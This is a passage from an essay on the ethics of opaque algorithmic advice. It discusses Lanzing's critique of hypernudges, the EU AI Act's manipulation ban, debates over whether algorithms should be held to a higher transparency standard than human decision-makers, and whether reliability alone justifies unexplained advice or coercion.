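She also compares hypernudges with Thaler's three standards for good nudges. A nudge should be transparent and never misleading, it should be easy to opt out of, and there should be good reason to believe it will make the person better off. A hypernudge can fail all three. Users may not notice it or know what the company wants from it, they may have to give up the whole service to escape it, and the company may profit from advice that does them no good.

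In Lanzing's example, an app advises a user to drink less alcohol and recommends self-help books, nearby doctors and insurance policies. The user can still run her life as she likes, so she has not lost her autonomy. But Lanzing thinks the app violates the user's decisional privacy, because people don't reasonably expect a business with something to sell to interfere in decisions about their health.

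One objection is that people buy fitness trackers because they want this interference. Lanzing replies that consent means little if users don't know how the company uses their data or how its practices may change. This reply is convincing for some uses of the data but not all. The woman who installed the walking app asked for messages about walking, but not for messages timed to make her buy shoes. So whether the message at six violates her decisional privacy depends mainly on what the company has optimised it for, which its engineers can tell her even if they can't explain the timing.

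Lanzing also rejects the suggestion that unhappy users should just stop using such devices. Employers and insurers increasingly pressure people to use them, and alternatives that respect privacy may cost more. She thinks it is unfair to make individuals responsible for a social and political problem.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act turns part of this debate into law. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans an AI system only if it meets several conditions together:

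- It uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby leads them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

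The ban differs most from Susser and colleagues' definition in its last condition. They think manipulation harms people even when it makes them healthier, but the ban doesn't cover an app that tricks someone into taking a pleasant walk. It would be much more likely to cover an app that learned to offer bets to gamblers just after heavy losses.

The ban applies even if distortion is only an effect of the system, so a company can't escape it just by saying it never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. But the ban also requires a manipulative technique to be purposeful, and a company might argue that its software found the technique without anyone choosing it. It may also be hard to prove that a system changed a particular decision. An experiment can show that a feed shifts average opinion by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, but not which users would have decided differently without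 it.

### Are people any easier to explain?

All these complaints may set too high a standard for software. A judge may believe that she gave a man a long sentence because of his record, when the real reason was his manner in court. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems. They suspect that people demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans can be.

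Across three experiments, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, their explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects an argument by Zerilli and colleagues. As Hill presents it, the argument is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

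The second step is doubtful even if the first is true, because a court's judges and its software could be equally opaque and both be too opaque. Someone who learns that judges misreport their reasons could sensibly ask for more checks on judges instead of fewer on software.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than humans in some kinds of situation. At least two differences between officials and software could support such a standard.

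An official's stated reason can bind her, even if it isn't her real reason. If she refuses a benefit because a form is missing, the applicant can supply the form and hold her to what she said. A post-hoc explanation of a model does not constrain the model's later outputs. For an applicant to rely on the explanation, the agency would have to promise to act on it whatever the model's next output was.

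Another problem is scale. If a whole country uses one model, a single mistake can affect everyone in a similar position. An applicant who appeals to a second official gets a fresh opinion, but running the same model again gives the same answer.

Software is also easier to test than officials are. An auditor can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the applicant's sex, which nobody can do with a judge. A fair standard might therefore demand more testing of software than of people.

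The comparison with humans defends private advice better than it defends government decisions. If a friend told the woman to walk home and could only say that he had a feeling it would do her good, he would not have wronged her. A tax inspector who could only give a feeling as his reason would be abusing his position, so showing that software is no worse than he is would hardly justify using it.

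### Is it enough that it works?

Another defence of opaque advice comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and patients would have gained nothing by refusing it until the mechanism was known. If a system has proved reliable, perhaps people can trust it in the same way.

The comparison with aspirin is weaker for the walking app. A painkiller trial measures pain relief, which is what the patient wants, but trials of the app might measure only steps. Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, while a company may retrain the app's model at any time.

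Not knowing how a treatment works is also different from not knowing why a doctor chose it. A doctor who can't explain the chemistry of aspirin can still say that she prescribed it for a headache, and the patient can reply that he doesn't have one. Nobody can say what prompted the message at six, so the woman can't correct this kind of mistake.

Within these limits, people can reasonably follow plenty of advice without an explanation. If the woman has good evidence that the app improves the health of people like her, and can ignore it when she likes, she doesn't need to know why it chose six o'clock.

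Reliability does less to justify coercion. Suppose that 90% of the people a tax model flags owe money. That is a good reason to inspect their returns. But if the agency flags 1,000 people and fines them all, it will fine 100 who owe nothing. The agency could tell them only that the model is usually right, but to contest the fine, they need to know what the agency thinks they did.

People also need explanations to plan. If the tax agency's rule is to review every return with business expenses above 30% of income, a shopkeeper who expects to exceed that limit can keep her receipts in order. If a learned model picks the returns instead, and the model changes every year, she can't tell which records will matter. The agency could help by listing the records honest taxpayers should keep, even if it couldn't explain the model. Uber's drivers had a similar problem when dynamic pricing made it harder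 to predict from experience what a trip would pay.

Advice can also become a form of power without any change to the software. Lanzing mentions insurers that adjust people's premiums if they use a tracker and meet health goals. Suppose the woman's insurer gave her the walking app and raised her premium each time she ignored a message. She could still take the bus, but her insurance would cost more. She would have good reason to ask why the message came at six, and whether the insurer had allowed for her bad knee.
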